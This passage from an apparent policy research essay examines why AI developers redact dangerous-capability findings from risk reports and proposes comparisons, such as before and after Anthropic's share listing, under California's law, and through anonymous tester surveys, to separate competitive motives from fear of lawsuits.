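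No internal messages about why an AI developer removed a dangerous-capability finding appear to have become public. The nearest equivalent is the messages from Meta's researchers about their lawyers' advice, which concern social media. No survey or interview study appears to have asked AI developers' staff about particular cuts, either. The claim that developers withhold findings because of competition therefore rests on both stated reasons and the pattern of redactions, while the claim that they do so because they fear lawsuits or political consequences rests almost entirely on inference.

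Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to say whether they agree with the stated reasons for its redactions and whether the hidden material affects any disagreement between them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants developers to go further and publish the evidence itself. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement that other experts can't check without the evidence. METR acknowledged that readers of its own study had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

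Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in that study but accepted them as necessary for getting it at all. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without giving it to rivals, if Congress kept it secret.

### Comparisons that could separate the motives

Anthropic's share listing makes it possible to test why the company redacts its risk reports, by comparing reports from before and after the listing. Its own policy requires it to publish the next one by mid-February 2027, which will be the first since its shares began trading. If fear of shareholders' lawsuits drives redaction, written judgements should become rarer or vaguer while the technical figures stay about the same. If competition drives it, the listing should make little difference.

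The comparison needs a control, because models and safeguards will have changed too. Google is a reasonable one, since its parent has been publicly listed since 2004. Suppose Anthropic's reports contain 20 clear judgements of danger before its listing and 12 after it, while Google's go from 20 to 17 over the same months. The listing could then account for about five of the eight fewer judgements in Anthropic's reports. With only two companies and a few documents, that would be only weak evidence.

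Anthropic's November warning to investors that it might "imminently" reach dramatically accelerated progress shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Securities law, rising estimates and METR's findings could each explain why the company went further than it had in August. The findings came out three days after the warning, but Anthropic knew they were coming.

New laws allow a similar test. California does not let developers redact their reports for fear of a lawsuit. If a developer began in 2026 to publish a type of judgement that it had always left out, and that judgement does not reveal secrets or help attackers, then fear of blame and lack of effort both become more likely reasons for the earlier omission. Most of the law's duties apply only once a developer's revenue passes a threshold, so researchers could compare start-ups' reports before and after they pass it with those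 of developers that stayed below it. This could help to separate the law's effect from general trends.

Old redactions can also help tell motives apart. The details of a training run lose their commercial value as rivals catch up, and a flaw stops being dangerous once it is repaired, but a damaging judgement in a report can still hurt the developer in court years later. If a developer restored the technical passages of its 2025 reports but kept the judgements hidden, neither competition nor misuse would be a good explanation for the remaining redactions.

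An anonymous survey of testers would be cheaper than any of these comparisons. Researchers could ask each tester about the last passage that someone removed from a report, and whether a biosecurity specialist, a lawyer, a research manager or the communications team requested the removal. This would be better than a general question about why their company withholds findings, which testers would mostly answer with the official reasons.
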